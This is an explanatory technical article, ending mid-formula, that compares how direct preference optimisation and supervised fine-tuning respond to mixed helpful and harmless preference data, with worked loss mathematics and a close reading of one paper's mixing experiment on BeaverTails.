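# How conflicting preference data affects direct preference optimisation and supervised fine-tuning

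## What are SFT and DPO, and in what ways can preference data conflict?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. Its first training, on a very large body of text, teaches it to continue almost any passage, but a useful assistant also has to answer questions and refuse dangerous ones, so developers train it further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two common methods for doing this. Both can use preference data, which records which of two responses somebody judged better. Such data often mixes different aims, or the judgements of people who want different things. Mixed data may affect one method more than the other; *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) suggested that DPO needs more uniform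 data.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, includes the request "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?" One reply recommends an app, and the other calls the plan an invasion of privacy and advises against it. An annotator who judges by harmlessness marks the refusal as better. If a second user had forgotten their password and asked for help getting into their own wifi, the annotator would prefer a reply that explains how to reset the router over one that declines to discuss getting into networks. The two requests share most of their words, and the labels favour opposite kinds of response, though neither label is a mistake. A person can see the difference at once, but the model has to learn it from the data.

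Each of these records is a preference pair: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (w for "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (l for "loser"). A preference dataset $D$ is a list of these pairs.

### The two losses

Training adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, so as to make a number called the loss smaller. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to the whole response $y$ after the prompt $x$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. SFT on chosen responses then minimises

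$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset. The loss falls when the chosen responses become more probable, and the rejected responses do not appear in it at all. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call this variant Preferred-FT. (SFT in general can use any good answers, including ones that people wrote for the purpose.)

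DPO needs a little more machinery, beginning with a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each response a hidden score $r(x, y)$ and takes the probability of a choice from the difference between two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \text{where } r_1 = r(x, y_1) \text{ and } r_2 = r(x, y_2).$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a person prefers the first response, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the first response is preferred, a gap of 1 in its favour gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Under this model, some labels will favour the lower-scoring response, more often when the scores are close. The model also gives each response a single score, whoever is judging and by whatever standard, which is less plausible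 when the data mixes judges or standards.

The older method for improving an assistant with preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that estimates $r$, and then train the language model by trial and error to write high-scoring responses. To keep the language model close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model, they maximise the average score minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A smaller $\beta$ penalises this movement less. RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

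Rafailov and colleagues got rid of the separate reward model with a piece of algebra. For any score function, the best model under the RLHF objective takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

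with $\pi^*$ for the best model. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to add up in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains depends on nothing but the two language models. Write $\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ for the amount by which training has changed the log-probability of the chosen response, and $\Delta_l$ for the same amount in the rejected one. The DPO loss is then

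$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_w - \beta \Delta_l)\big].$$

Each of the two terms inside the bracket is an implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable.

When $\beta$ is smaller, the same preference labels require a much larger change in the model's probabilities. A 73% preference corresponds to a score gap of 1. To reach that gap at $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has to grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, it has to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Because a response contains many tokens, small changes in each token's probability can multiply to produce a factor this large.

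The two models are identical when training starts, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by $\sigma$ applied to the difference between the two implicit rewards, rejected minus chosen. This weight starts at one half, rises towards one on pairs the model orders wrongly, and falls towards zero on pairs it orders correctly by a wide margin. The SFT loss gives every chosen response the same weight throughout training.

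### What each loss leaves free

SFT raises the absolute probability of the chosen response. DPO constrains only how the chosen response changes relative to the rejected one. Some invented numbers for the neighbour's wifi make the difference plain. In the reference model both replies have a log-probability of −50, and A, B and C are three places where training might end up, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Model | Log-probability of the refusal (chosen) | Log-probability of the hacking advice (rejected) | SFT loss | DPO loss |
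|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −50 | −50 | 50 | 0.69 |
| A | −45 | −55 | 45 | 0.31 |
| B | −55 | −65 | 55 | 0.31 |
| C | −45 | −40 | 45 | 0.97 |

Models A and B have the same DPO loss because in both, the refusal's log-probability has risen by 10 relative to that of the hacking advice. But in B the refusal has become about 150 times less probable than at the start. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which nobody compared and which may be good or bad. Researchers call this fall in the refusal's probability likelihood displacement. The SFT loss differs clearly between A and B, but it is the same for A and C. In C, the refusal has become more probable and the hacking advice even more so.

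In practice, DPO often follows SFT. The reference model has usually already been trained with SFT, and where no such model existed, Rafailov and colleagues made one by first fine-tuning on the chosen responses. A comparison of "SFT" with "DPO" can therefore mean SFT alone against SFT followed by DPO, or SFT and DPO applied separately to the same starting model.

### HH-RLHF and BeaverTails

Much of the work on helpfulness and harmlessness uses two public datasets. The AI company Anthropic built the older one, HH-RLHF, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpful part, they asked for advice or for help with a task and picked the more helpful response. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into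 bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* response, so the published data labels the other response "chosen". The workers mostly used their own sense of what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. Three batches of data together contain about 118,000 helpful comparisons and 44,000 harmless ones.

Many of the harmless responses are bare refusals. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* describes them as responses in which the model refrains from answering. Anthropic's researchers had seen the problem early. Bai, Jones and colleagues thought that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. In the later *Constitutional AI* paper, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote that their crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

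However, many of the chosen responses in this data are not real refusals. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the conversations labelled "chosen" in the harmless part. Only 11.8% contained a refusal on safety grounds or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed by repeating the question, misunderstanding it or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were still harmful, and were chosen because the alternative was worse. Agreement between annotators was moderate on the 400 conversations that were read twice, but the overall proportions hardly shifted. SFT on chosen responses directly makes the harmful ones more probable, whereas DPO uses them only as the better response in a pair.

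Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails* to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. Their prompts come from collections of provocative questions, and a small open model, Alpaca-7B, wrote several answers to each. Annotators first checked every answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each prompt once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, safe answers always rank above unsafe ones, and the guidelines place an answer with advice, facts or legal grounds above a flat refusal. In the helpfulness ranking, annotators had to ignore law and morality, so a more detailed criminal plan ranks higher. The larger release contains 361,903 comparisons on each measure, for 16,851 prompts.

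BeaverTails seems to contain fewer non-answers than HH-RLHF. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a classifier on their own annotations, and it flagged 19% of the BeaverTails answers that annotators had marked harmless as unhelpful. In the hand-read sample of HH-RLHF, non-answers made up nearly four fifths of the chosen responses that were not harmful. The classifier is only 79% accurate on that class, but its errors are hardly enough to explain so large a difference.

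The structure of the two datasets matters at least as much as their quality. In HH-RLHF, the two aims belong to different conversations, mostly on different subjects. Chehbouni and colleagues found cooking, history and holidays in the helpful part and piracy, relationships and alcohol in the harmless part. The only topic they found in both was talking to an assistant. Nearly identical requests, like the two about wifi, may therefore be less common there than the example suggests. In BeaverTails, both rankings cover the same answers to the same prompts, and all the prompts come from deliberately provocative collections. So "helpful" training data from BeaverTails is different in kind from "helpful" training data from HH-RLHF.

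### Five kinds of heterogeneity

Heterogeneous preference data can mean at least five things, which are easily confused. The wifi requests illustrate *different aims on different prompts*, because one pair is labelled for harmlessness and the other for helpfulness. The labels do not contradict each other, so a model that can tell the prompts apart can satisfy both. They interfere only to the extent that the model treats the prompts as alike.

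Preference data can also contain *opposite labels on the same prompt*. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. A detailed, accurate recipe is preferred for helpfulness but rejected for harmlessness. If both labels go into one training set without a record of which measure each came from, no single score for the recipe can agree with both. The wifi requests are a milder case of this conflict.

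*Disagreement among annotators* can arise even when they all follow the same instruction. When asked to pick the more helpful answer, one person may want three sentences and another a page. Agreement is low in both datasets. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, and BeaverTails annotators agreed with each other 62.39% of the time on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Differences of taste lower these figures, but so do near-ties and mistakes. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats these three causes separately and uses "heterogeneity" only for diversity among annotators, which is narrower than the usage here.

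*Random label noise* means labels that are wrong by the annotator's own standard, such as when someone prefers the left-hand answer but clicks on the right-hand one. A difference of taste tends to recur when the same person judges a similar pair, unlike a slip, but a dataset with one label per pair gives no way to tell them apart. Errors can also be concentrated on one kind of prompt rather than random. In early trials at Anthropic, workers had to provoke the model and also pick its *least* harmful response, and this confusing task often led to mistakes.

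*Uneven numbers of comparisons* can occur without any disagreement. In the smaller BeaverTails release, about three quarters of the prompts have three responses and about a fifth have six. Three responses make three pairs and six make fifteen, so if training uses every pair, a prompt with six responses counts five times as much as a prompt with three. One aim can also have more comparisons than another. Anthropic's last batch of data for HH-RLHF added 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness and none for harmlessness.

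## Where does the claim that DPO needs more uniform data come from?

The claim comes from one sentence in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, a June 2024 paper by Megh Thakkar, Quentin Fournier and colleagues, most of them at the Quebec AI institute Mila or at IBM Research. They ran more than 300 experiments to help researchers with one graphics card choose a dataset, a training method and a starting model. In a short subsection on mixing two kinds of preference data, they report that mixing did more harm with DPO than with SFT, and infer that DPO "requires more uniform preference samples". The abstract doesn't repeat this claim, and neither do the lists of takeaways, which warn only that mixing often does harm, whichever method one uses.

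Ji and colleagues had already seen this harm in RLHF when they had annotators rank answers by a composite of helpfulness and harmlessness. Judged by GPT-4, the resulting model beat the untrained Alpaca-7B 65% of the time on helpfulness and 69% on harmlessness. Their main model, which learned from separate rankings for the two qualities, won 86% and 83% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues added a comparison of SFT and DPO on the same mixture.

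### The experiment

The mixing experiment uses a version of BeaverTails in which each record has a prompt, two responses, a safety label for each response and a label showing which response is better. For the helpful set, Thakkar and colleagues used the better response as chosen and the other as rejected, which gave 297,394 pairs. For the harmless set, they kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, which left 46,625. The mixed set combines the two.

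They trained two models on each set. Mistral-7B is a base model, trained only to continue text. Mistral-7B-Instruct is the same model after further training to follow instructions. SFT and DPO each started directly from these models, so no DPO run followed an SFT run.

To save memory, they trained low-rank adapters instead of the models themselves. A language model consists largely of big matrices of numbers, called weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the adapted matrix as

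$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the correction. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix has about 131,000, less than 1% as many. A variant called QLoRA saves more memory by storing weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits each. The published mixing results all come from QLoRA.

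Each run used 700 steps of 16 examples, 11,200 in total, and the researchers repeated every experiment with five random seeds. On BeaverTails, an SFT run took about 15 minutes and a DPO run about an hour.

They published three measurements for the mixed models. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains 23 difficult reasoning tasks. Both are scored by the share of correct answers. For the third, RealToxicity, the models responded to the 1,000 most severe prompts from a collection meant to draw out toxic language. A small classifier, *ToxicityModel* by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa, then scored the responses. Its scores are positive for non-toxic text and negative for toxic text, and have no upper or lower limit. In the classifier's documentation, a polite refusal to supply insults scores 9.6 and a list of insults scores −7.3.

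### What happened to the two models

The average RealToxicity scores were as follows.

| Training data | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Base, SFT | Base, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.273 | 1.273 | 1.255 | 1.255 |
| Harmless | 1.981 | 3.520 | 1.863 | −3.701 |
| Helpful | 1.145 | 2.170 | 1.571 | −9.375 |
| Mixed | 0.991 | −0.025 | 1.239 | −9.419 |

The claim rests mainly on results from the Instruct model. A simple way to measure the effect of mixing is to compare the mixed model's score with the average of the two single-aim models. For SFT, that average is 1.563, and the mixed model scored about 0.57 lower. For DPO, the average is 2.845, and the mixed model scored about 2.87 lower, a drop five times as large. With both methods, the mixed model also scored below each single-aim model and below the starting model.

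Mixing had little effect on the other two tests. For the Instruct model, it lowered MMLU by 0.05 percentage points under SFT and 0.1 under DPO, again compared with the single-aim average. On BBH the losses were 0.15 points and 1.3 points. The 1.3-point loss is consistent with the RealToxicity result, but it amounts to about 85 of the 6,511 questions. The pattern reversed in the base model, where SFT lost 1.1 points on MMLU and half a point on BBH, while DPO gained slightly on both. So nearly all the evidence that mixing hurts DPO more than SFT comes from one column of toxicity scores.

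Those scores also measure only part of what the two datasets teach. Ji and colleagues themselves argued against judging answers only by the toxicity of single utterances. Instructions for making methamphetamine, for example, are harmful even if they contain no toxic language. For helpfulness, MMLU and BBH measure knowledge and reasoning more than the quality of an assistant's answers. Thakkar and colleagues ran two more relevant tests on the single-aim models, but reported no results from either for the mixed models. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's answers, and Red-Instruct uses 200 harmful questions.

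### The base model had already collapsed

The base model's results also appear to support the claim, but they don't show that mixing aims harms DPO, because DPO on helpful data alone scored almost as low. The mixed score is 2.88 below the average of the two single-aim DPO scores (−6.54), almost exactly the loss in the Instruct model. However, the model trained only on helpful data, with no mixture of aims, had already fallen to −9.375, and adding harmless data changed this by only 0.044.

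A likelier cause is that the base model had never learned to follow instructions. *Zephyr* (2023) fine-tuned the same base model, Mistral-7B. After one epoch of DPO without earlier SFT, the model scored 4.76 on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability graded by GPT-4. With SFT first, it scored 7.00. The preference data came from a different dataset, which did not deliberately mix helpful and harmless labels. Thakkar and colleagues themselves attributed the collapse to the base model, which they thought could not represent the reward well, and advised applying SFT before DPO.

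This cannot fully explain the collapse, which did not happen in every base model or with every dataset. The same Mistral-7B had toxicity scores above 3 after DPO on HH-RLHF, and LLaMA-1, another base model, stayed above 2 after DPO on either BeaverTails set. The combination of Mistral-7B, BeaverTails and DPO seems to have been particularly unstable. The precision of the weights also mattered. After DPO on the harmless set, base Mistral-7B scored −3.701 with QLoRA but 0.641 with ordinary LoRA. This 4.3-point difference is larger than the total loss that mixing caused in the Instruct model.

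### How large is a loss of 2.87?

This leaves the Instruct model, where single-aim DPO worked well and mixing aims did make results worse. How much more mixing hurt DPO than SFT depends on the measure used.

DPO had more to lose from mixing, because single-aim DPO had raised the Instruct model's score by 1.57 on average, and single-aim SFT by only 0.29. Relative to these gains, the losses from mixing were similar, at 1.8 times the gain for DPO and 2.0 times for SFT, though the SFT ratio is fragile because it divides by a small number. However, losing the gains alone would only have returned each model to its starting score. The mixed DPO model ended 1.30 below the starting model and the mixed SFT model 0.28 below, so by that measure DPO still did over four times as much harm.

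A more basic reason to expect a difference is that SFT hardly responded to which of the two sets it received. On Red-Instruct, where 100 means that no attack succeeded, Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-1, scored 10.5 after SFT on the harmless set and 9.5 after SFT on the helpful one. After DPO the scores were 99.5 and 10.5. If two datasets produce nearly the same model, mixing them can do little harm. DPO, at least in this test, learned what distinguished the two sets, so combining them could weaken what it learned. One could call this sensitivity to mixed data, but learning such distinctions is also the reason to use DPO.

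The size of the loss is harder to judge because the scores have no upper or lower limit. If the logistic function converts the average scores into probabilities of non-toxic text, mixing took DPO from about 95% to 49% and SFT from 83% to 73%, so DPO still lost more. But DPO's average near zero could mean that every response became somewhat more toxic, or that just under a quarter of the responses fell to about −9.4, the level of the collapsed base model, while the rest stayed as they were. The second case would look more like a training failure than a compromise between two aims. The paper doesn't include a distribution of scores or any sample responses, which would have shown which case occurred.

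Thakkar and colleagues used five seeds but did not report the spread across them, which would have helped here. Some of the scores clearly changed a good deal during training. When they trained Vicuna on BeaverTails with SFT, the toxicity score went from 2.00 after 1,600 examples to 1.42 after 3,200 and 2.23 after 4,800. These changes are larger than the SFT loss of 0.57 but well below the DPO loss, though nobody knows how much DPO scores vary between seeds.

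### Two losses or two recipes?

SFT and DPO differed in more than their loss functions. Thakkar and colleagues searched for a good adapter rank and $\alpha$ for each method separately, and ended up with these settings:

| Setting | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter rank $r$ | 64 | 16 |
| $\alpha$ | 16 | 32 |
| Scaling factor $\alpha/r$ | 0.25 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| Learning-rate schedule | constant | cosine |
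| Kinds of matrix with an adapter | 2 | 7 |

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was four times higher for SFT, but the scaling factor was eight times higher for DPO. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) cites theoretical work in which tuning one of these settings is equivalent to tuning the other, so the differences partly cancel. But DPO also adapted seven kinds of matrix in each layer, compared with two for SFT, and DPO's learning rate decreased over the run. It is hard to tell which method could change the model more.

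Tuning each method separately is reasonable for getting the best result from each, but it is less suited to showing what DPO itself requires. A stronger adapter could increase the effect of any dataset, good or bad. The paper also doesn't report the value of DPO's $\beta$, and the damage from mixing might well depend on it. A fairer test would give both methods the same adapters and repeat the DPO runs at several values of $\beta$.

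### How many examples of each aim?

All runs had the same length, so the mixed models saw fewer examples of each aim than the single-aim models did. Thakkar and colleagues did not state the proportions of the mixture. If they drew equally from both sets, the mixed models saw 5,600 examples of each aim instead of 11,200. If they simply pooled the two sets, helpful pairs made up 86% of the mixture, and a run contained only about 1,500 harmless pairs.

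Shorter training alone can lower the score. In the paper's SFT runs with LLaMA-1 on BeaverTails, the toxicity score was about 1.6 halfway through and 2.0 at the end. Mixing lowered the base Mistral model's score by 0.48 under SFT, so most of that loss could be due to having half as many examples of each aim. But Vicuna's score was about the same halfway through as at the end, which suggests that shorter training explains less of the loss in models that already follow instructions.

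This explanation is weakest for the most important result. A DPO model trained on half the harmless examples should score between its starting 1.273 and the 3.520 achieved with the full harmless set. If the mixture was mostly helpful data, the score should be close to 2.170. The actual score was −0.025, lower than either prediction. The explanation could still hold if the score dips early in training and recovers later. Something like that happened in an SFT run with Vicuna on HH-RLHF, where the score rose from −1.55 after 4,800 examples to 0.03 after 11,200. Otherwise, something about combining the data made the model worse.

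### Were there conflicting labels?

Thakkar and colleagues wrote that the losses "might arise" because the model is trained on conflicting responses to prompts that may be similar. This is plausible, since training on one prompt also changes the model's answers to prompts like it. But they did not test it. They did not count the conflicts in their mixture, compare prompts with and without a conflicting neighbour, or retrain without the conflicts.

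It is unclear how much the labels in the helpful and harmless sets conflict. Both sets come from the same pool of pairs, and for the harmless set the paper describes selecting samples where "the response" was safe and the second response unsafe. If "the response" means the better one, every harmless pair is also in the helpful set, with the same response chosen. The mixture would then contain no pair with opposite labels, and would differ from the helpful set only by giving extra weight to pairs where the better response was also the safe one. In that case, conflicting labels would be an unlikely cause of the damage.

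The researchers may instead have taken every pair with one safe and one unsafe response, and marked the safe one as chosen. Some labels would then contradict those in the helpful set, wherever annotators had judged the unsafe response better. But the harmless set is less than a sixth the size of the helpful one, which limits the number of such cases. If a run used 11,200 examples, drawn at random and equally from both sets, only about a hundred pairs would appear in both halves, and not all of those would have reversed labels. The same prompt would recur much more often with different pairs of answers, because even the larger BeaverTails release has fewer than 17,000 prompts. So if conflict caused the damage, it was probably mostly through different answers to the same or similar prompts, and less through direct contradictions.

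Going from "this mixture did harm" to "DPO needs more uniform data" is an even bigger leap, because each method was tested on only one mixture, from one dataset and in one unstated proportion. Nobody varied how uniform the data was. Elsewhere in the same paper, Thakkar and colleagues compare HH-RLHF with the more informative BeaverTails and conclude that, on helpfulness, SFT responds more than DPO to the quality of the data. This makes it hard to defend a general statement about which method is more "sensitive" to its data, though it doesn't contradict the sentence about DPO, because quality and uniformity are different things.

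### Merging the models instead of the data

Thakkar and colleagues also merged the models they had trained separately on harmless and helpful data, combining their weights into one model without further training. One technique, spherical interpolation (Slerp), moves from one set of weights towards the other along an arc. The other, DARE, randomly drops many of the changes that fine-tuning made to each model and enlarges the rest to compensate. They used DARE together with TIES, a rule for handling weights that the two models changed in opposite directions.

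The published results for Slerp seem to have their labels switched. The merge of the two base models trained with SFT has a toxicity score of −9.115, although both of those models scored above 1.5. The merge of the two collapsed DPO models has a healthy 1.604. With the two labels exchanged, the scores for the Instruct model are:

| Instruct model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two single-aim models | 1.563 | 2.845 |
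| One model trained on mixed data | 0.991 | −0.025 |
| Slerp merge | 1.873 | 3.311 |
| DARE merge | 2.207 | 3.717 |

Both kinds of merge beat training on the mixture under both methods, and DPO benefited more. The DARE merge of the DPO models scored above the model trained only on harmless data. It also kept its ability to follow instructions, winning 15.7% of comparisons against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, while the two original models won 13.0% and 15.3%. The Slerp merge of the DPO models kept the low toxicity but lost much of the helpfulness, winning only about 9% of comparisons (8% if the published labels are right after all).

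The DARE merge of the base model's two DPO versions scored −8.602, hardly better than the worse of the two. The researchers reported their best overall results from a DARE merge of all four models, two from SFT and two from DPO. That merge did score best on MMLU for the Instruct model and on BBH for the base model. But for the Instruct model, it won only 9.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons and had a toxicity score of 2.938, both much worse than the results for the DARE merge of the two DPO models.

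The Instruct model could therefore hold what it learned through DPO from helpful data and from harmless data in one set of weights. The trouble arose when it learned both in the same run. This fits the idea that the two kinds of examples interfere during training, but the merged models had also received twice as much training, with 11,200 examples of each aim. A mixed run of 1,400 steps, with equal numbers from each set, would have removed that difference.

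## What does each method learn when labels for the same prompt disagree?

Suppose a user asks how to get into a wifi network without the password and doesn't say whose network it is. The model has two possible responses, complying and refusing. Many annotators compare the two, and a share $p$ of their labels favours complying. This conflict is simple enough that we can work out exactly what policy SFT and DPO each produce if training continues until the loss stops falling.

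### Where each loss reaches its minimum

Write $q$ for the probability that the trained model complies, so that it refuses with probability $1-q$. The chosen response complies in a share $p$ of the pairs and refuses in the rest, which makes the SFT loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q).$$

If a fraction $p$ of the labels favour complying and the SFT model complies with probability $q$, the slope of the expected loss with respect to $q$ is $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero when $q = p$. So if 60% of the labels favour complying, the SFT model complies 60% of the time, whatever it did before training.

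For DPO, the starting point matters. Let $q_{\text{ref}}$ be the probability that the reference model complies, and let $m$ be the implicit reward for complying minus the implicit reward for refusing:

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{q_{\text{ref}}}{1-q_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

A pair in which complying won contributes $-\log\sigma(m)$ to the loss. A pair in which refusing won contributes $-\log\sigma(-m)$, which is the same as $-\log(1-\sigma(m))$. On average,

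$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(m)).$$

This is the SFT loss with $\sigma(m)$ in place of $q$, so its minimum is at $\sigma(m) = p$. In other words, DPO also copies the split in the labels, but into the implicit rewards and not directly into the model's behaviour. To get the behaviour, solve $\sigma(m) = p$ for $m$, which gives $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and divide by $\beta$:

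$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_{\text{ref}}}{1-q_{\text{ref}}}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The odds of complying are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds in the labels raised to the power $1/\beta$, which is the tenth power at $\beta = 0.1$. The table shows how often each trained model would comply.

| Labels that favour complying | SFT | DPO, β = 1, reference complies 50% | DPO, β = 0.1, reference complies 50% | DPO, β = 0.1, reference complies 10% |
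|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 45% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 55% | 55% | 55% | 88% | 45% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 98% | 86% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 99.98% | 99.8% |

If the reference model complies half the time, SFT and DPO learn the same compliance rate at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO turns a small majority into a much larger one. Raising the share of labels that favour complying from 45% to 55% raises the SFT model's compliance rate by ten percentage points and the DPO model's from 12% to 88%. Near an even split, DPO responds $1/\beta$ times as strongly as SFT to a change in the labels, which here is ten times. If annotators were evenly divided and a developer collected 100 labels, chance alone would put the observed share off by five points or more over a third of the time. Developers often choose an even smaller $\beta$, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?*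 (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.03 to 0.1 as the usual range. At 0.03, a 55% majority would make the model comply 99.9% of the time.

Further from a tie, the SFT model becomes the more sensitive of the two. As the share of labels favouring compliance rises from 70% to 90%, the SFT model's compliance rises with it, while the DPO model hardly changes because it already complies almost always. DPO is therefore more sensitive than SFT to which side has the majority, but less sensitive to the size of that majority.

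When the labels are exactly tied, their odds are 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so DPO leaves the model at its reference, while SFT moves it to 50%. The two methods can also move the model in opposite directions. If the reference model complies 10% of the time and 45% of the labels favour complying, SFT raises compliance to 45%, while DPO lowers it to 1.5% because most labels favour refusing.

The agreement at $\beta = 1$ also depends on the reference model being evenly split. If the reference model complies 10% of the time and 60% of labels favour complying, DPO at $\beta = 1$ produces a model that complies only 14% of the time. Getting it to comply half the time would take a 90% majority at $\beta = 1$, but only 55.5% at $\beta = 0.1$. A large $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference, while a small one exaggerates the majority in the labels. Unless the reference model is evenly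 split, no value of $\beta$ makes DPO match the label proportions for every $p$.

A real model can write many responses besides the two that annotators compared. SFT drives the probability of those other responses towards zero on this prompt, while DPO determines only the odds between the two compared responses. When the comparisons include three or more responses, the result also depends on which pairs the annotators saw.

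### When is it better to follow the majority?

Which method does better depends a good deal on why the labels disagree. If refusing is correct and annotators mislabel a fifth of the pairs by accident, the SFT model complies 20% of the time, which is terrible for a dangerous request. The DPO model, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, complies about once in a million. For questions with a right answer, DPO works rather like a majority vote, which is a good way to remove random errors.

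On matters of taste or opinion, a majority vote loses information that may be important. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. Its decision might depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, so a model that always reports the majority's choice would be a poor guide. Xiao, Li and colleagues call a model "preference matching" if it gives each response as often as the scores imply people would pick it. They want this only on prompts with no single correct answer, where the response depends on personal opinion.

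A model that matches the split in users' preferences can satisfy fewer of them than one that favours the majority. Suppose 60% of users want coffee suggestions, 40% want tea, and the model can't tell who is who. A model that suggests coffee 60% of the time gives users what they want in 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while the DPO model, which suggests coffee 98% of the time, does so in almost 60%. Matching the split is better when the user needs a range of answers, for example when a researcher simulates public opinion or a writer wants varied suggestions. For a single answer to an unknown user, the majority's favourite is the better choice, even though the minority almost never gets what it wants.

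Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make this argument more generally. They judge models by win rate, the probability that people prefer a model's response to a competing model's, and prove that SFT on chosen responses generally cannot reach the best possible win rate. If both responses in each pair come from the starting model, SFT raises the win rate against that model above 50% by twice the variance in win rate across its responses. A starting model whose responses are all about equally good therefore gains almost nothing. In the wifi example, suppose the reference model complies half the time and 60% of labels favour complying. The SFT model would then win 51% of comparisons with the reference model, counting two identical responses as half a win. The DPO model would win 54.8%, and the maximum is 55%.

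Neither defence of majority rule works well for data that mixes different aims, because the majority may only reflect how many comparisons a developer happened to buy for each aim. If Thakkar and colleagues pooled their two BeaverTails sets, 86% of the pairs came from the helpful one. Suppose that, for some prompt, every helpful label favoured complying and every harmless label favoured refusing, in those proportions. SFT would then give a model that complies 86% of the time, and DPO one that almost always complies. With a balanced mixture, a few hundred extra pairs on one side could decide the DPO model's behaviour. In this limited sense, the mathematics supports the idea that DPO needs more carefully composed data than SFT. The labels don't have to be uniform, but each kind of prompt needs a clear majority that the developer intended.

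### A general formula, and a factor of two

The same amplification appears in a theorem by Pan and colleagues that covers any number of responses. For a given prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the share of pairs in which $y$ is the chosen response and $\pi_l(y)$ the share in which it is the rejected one. Their Theorem 4.3 gives the model that minimises the DPO loss as

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

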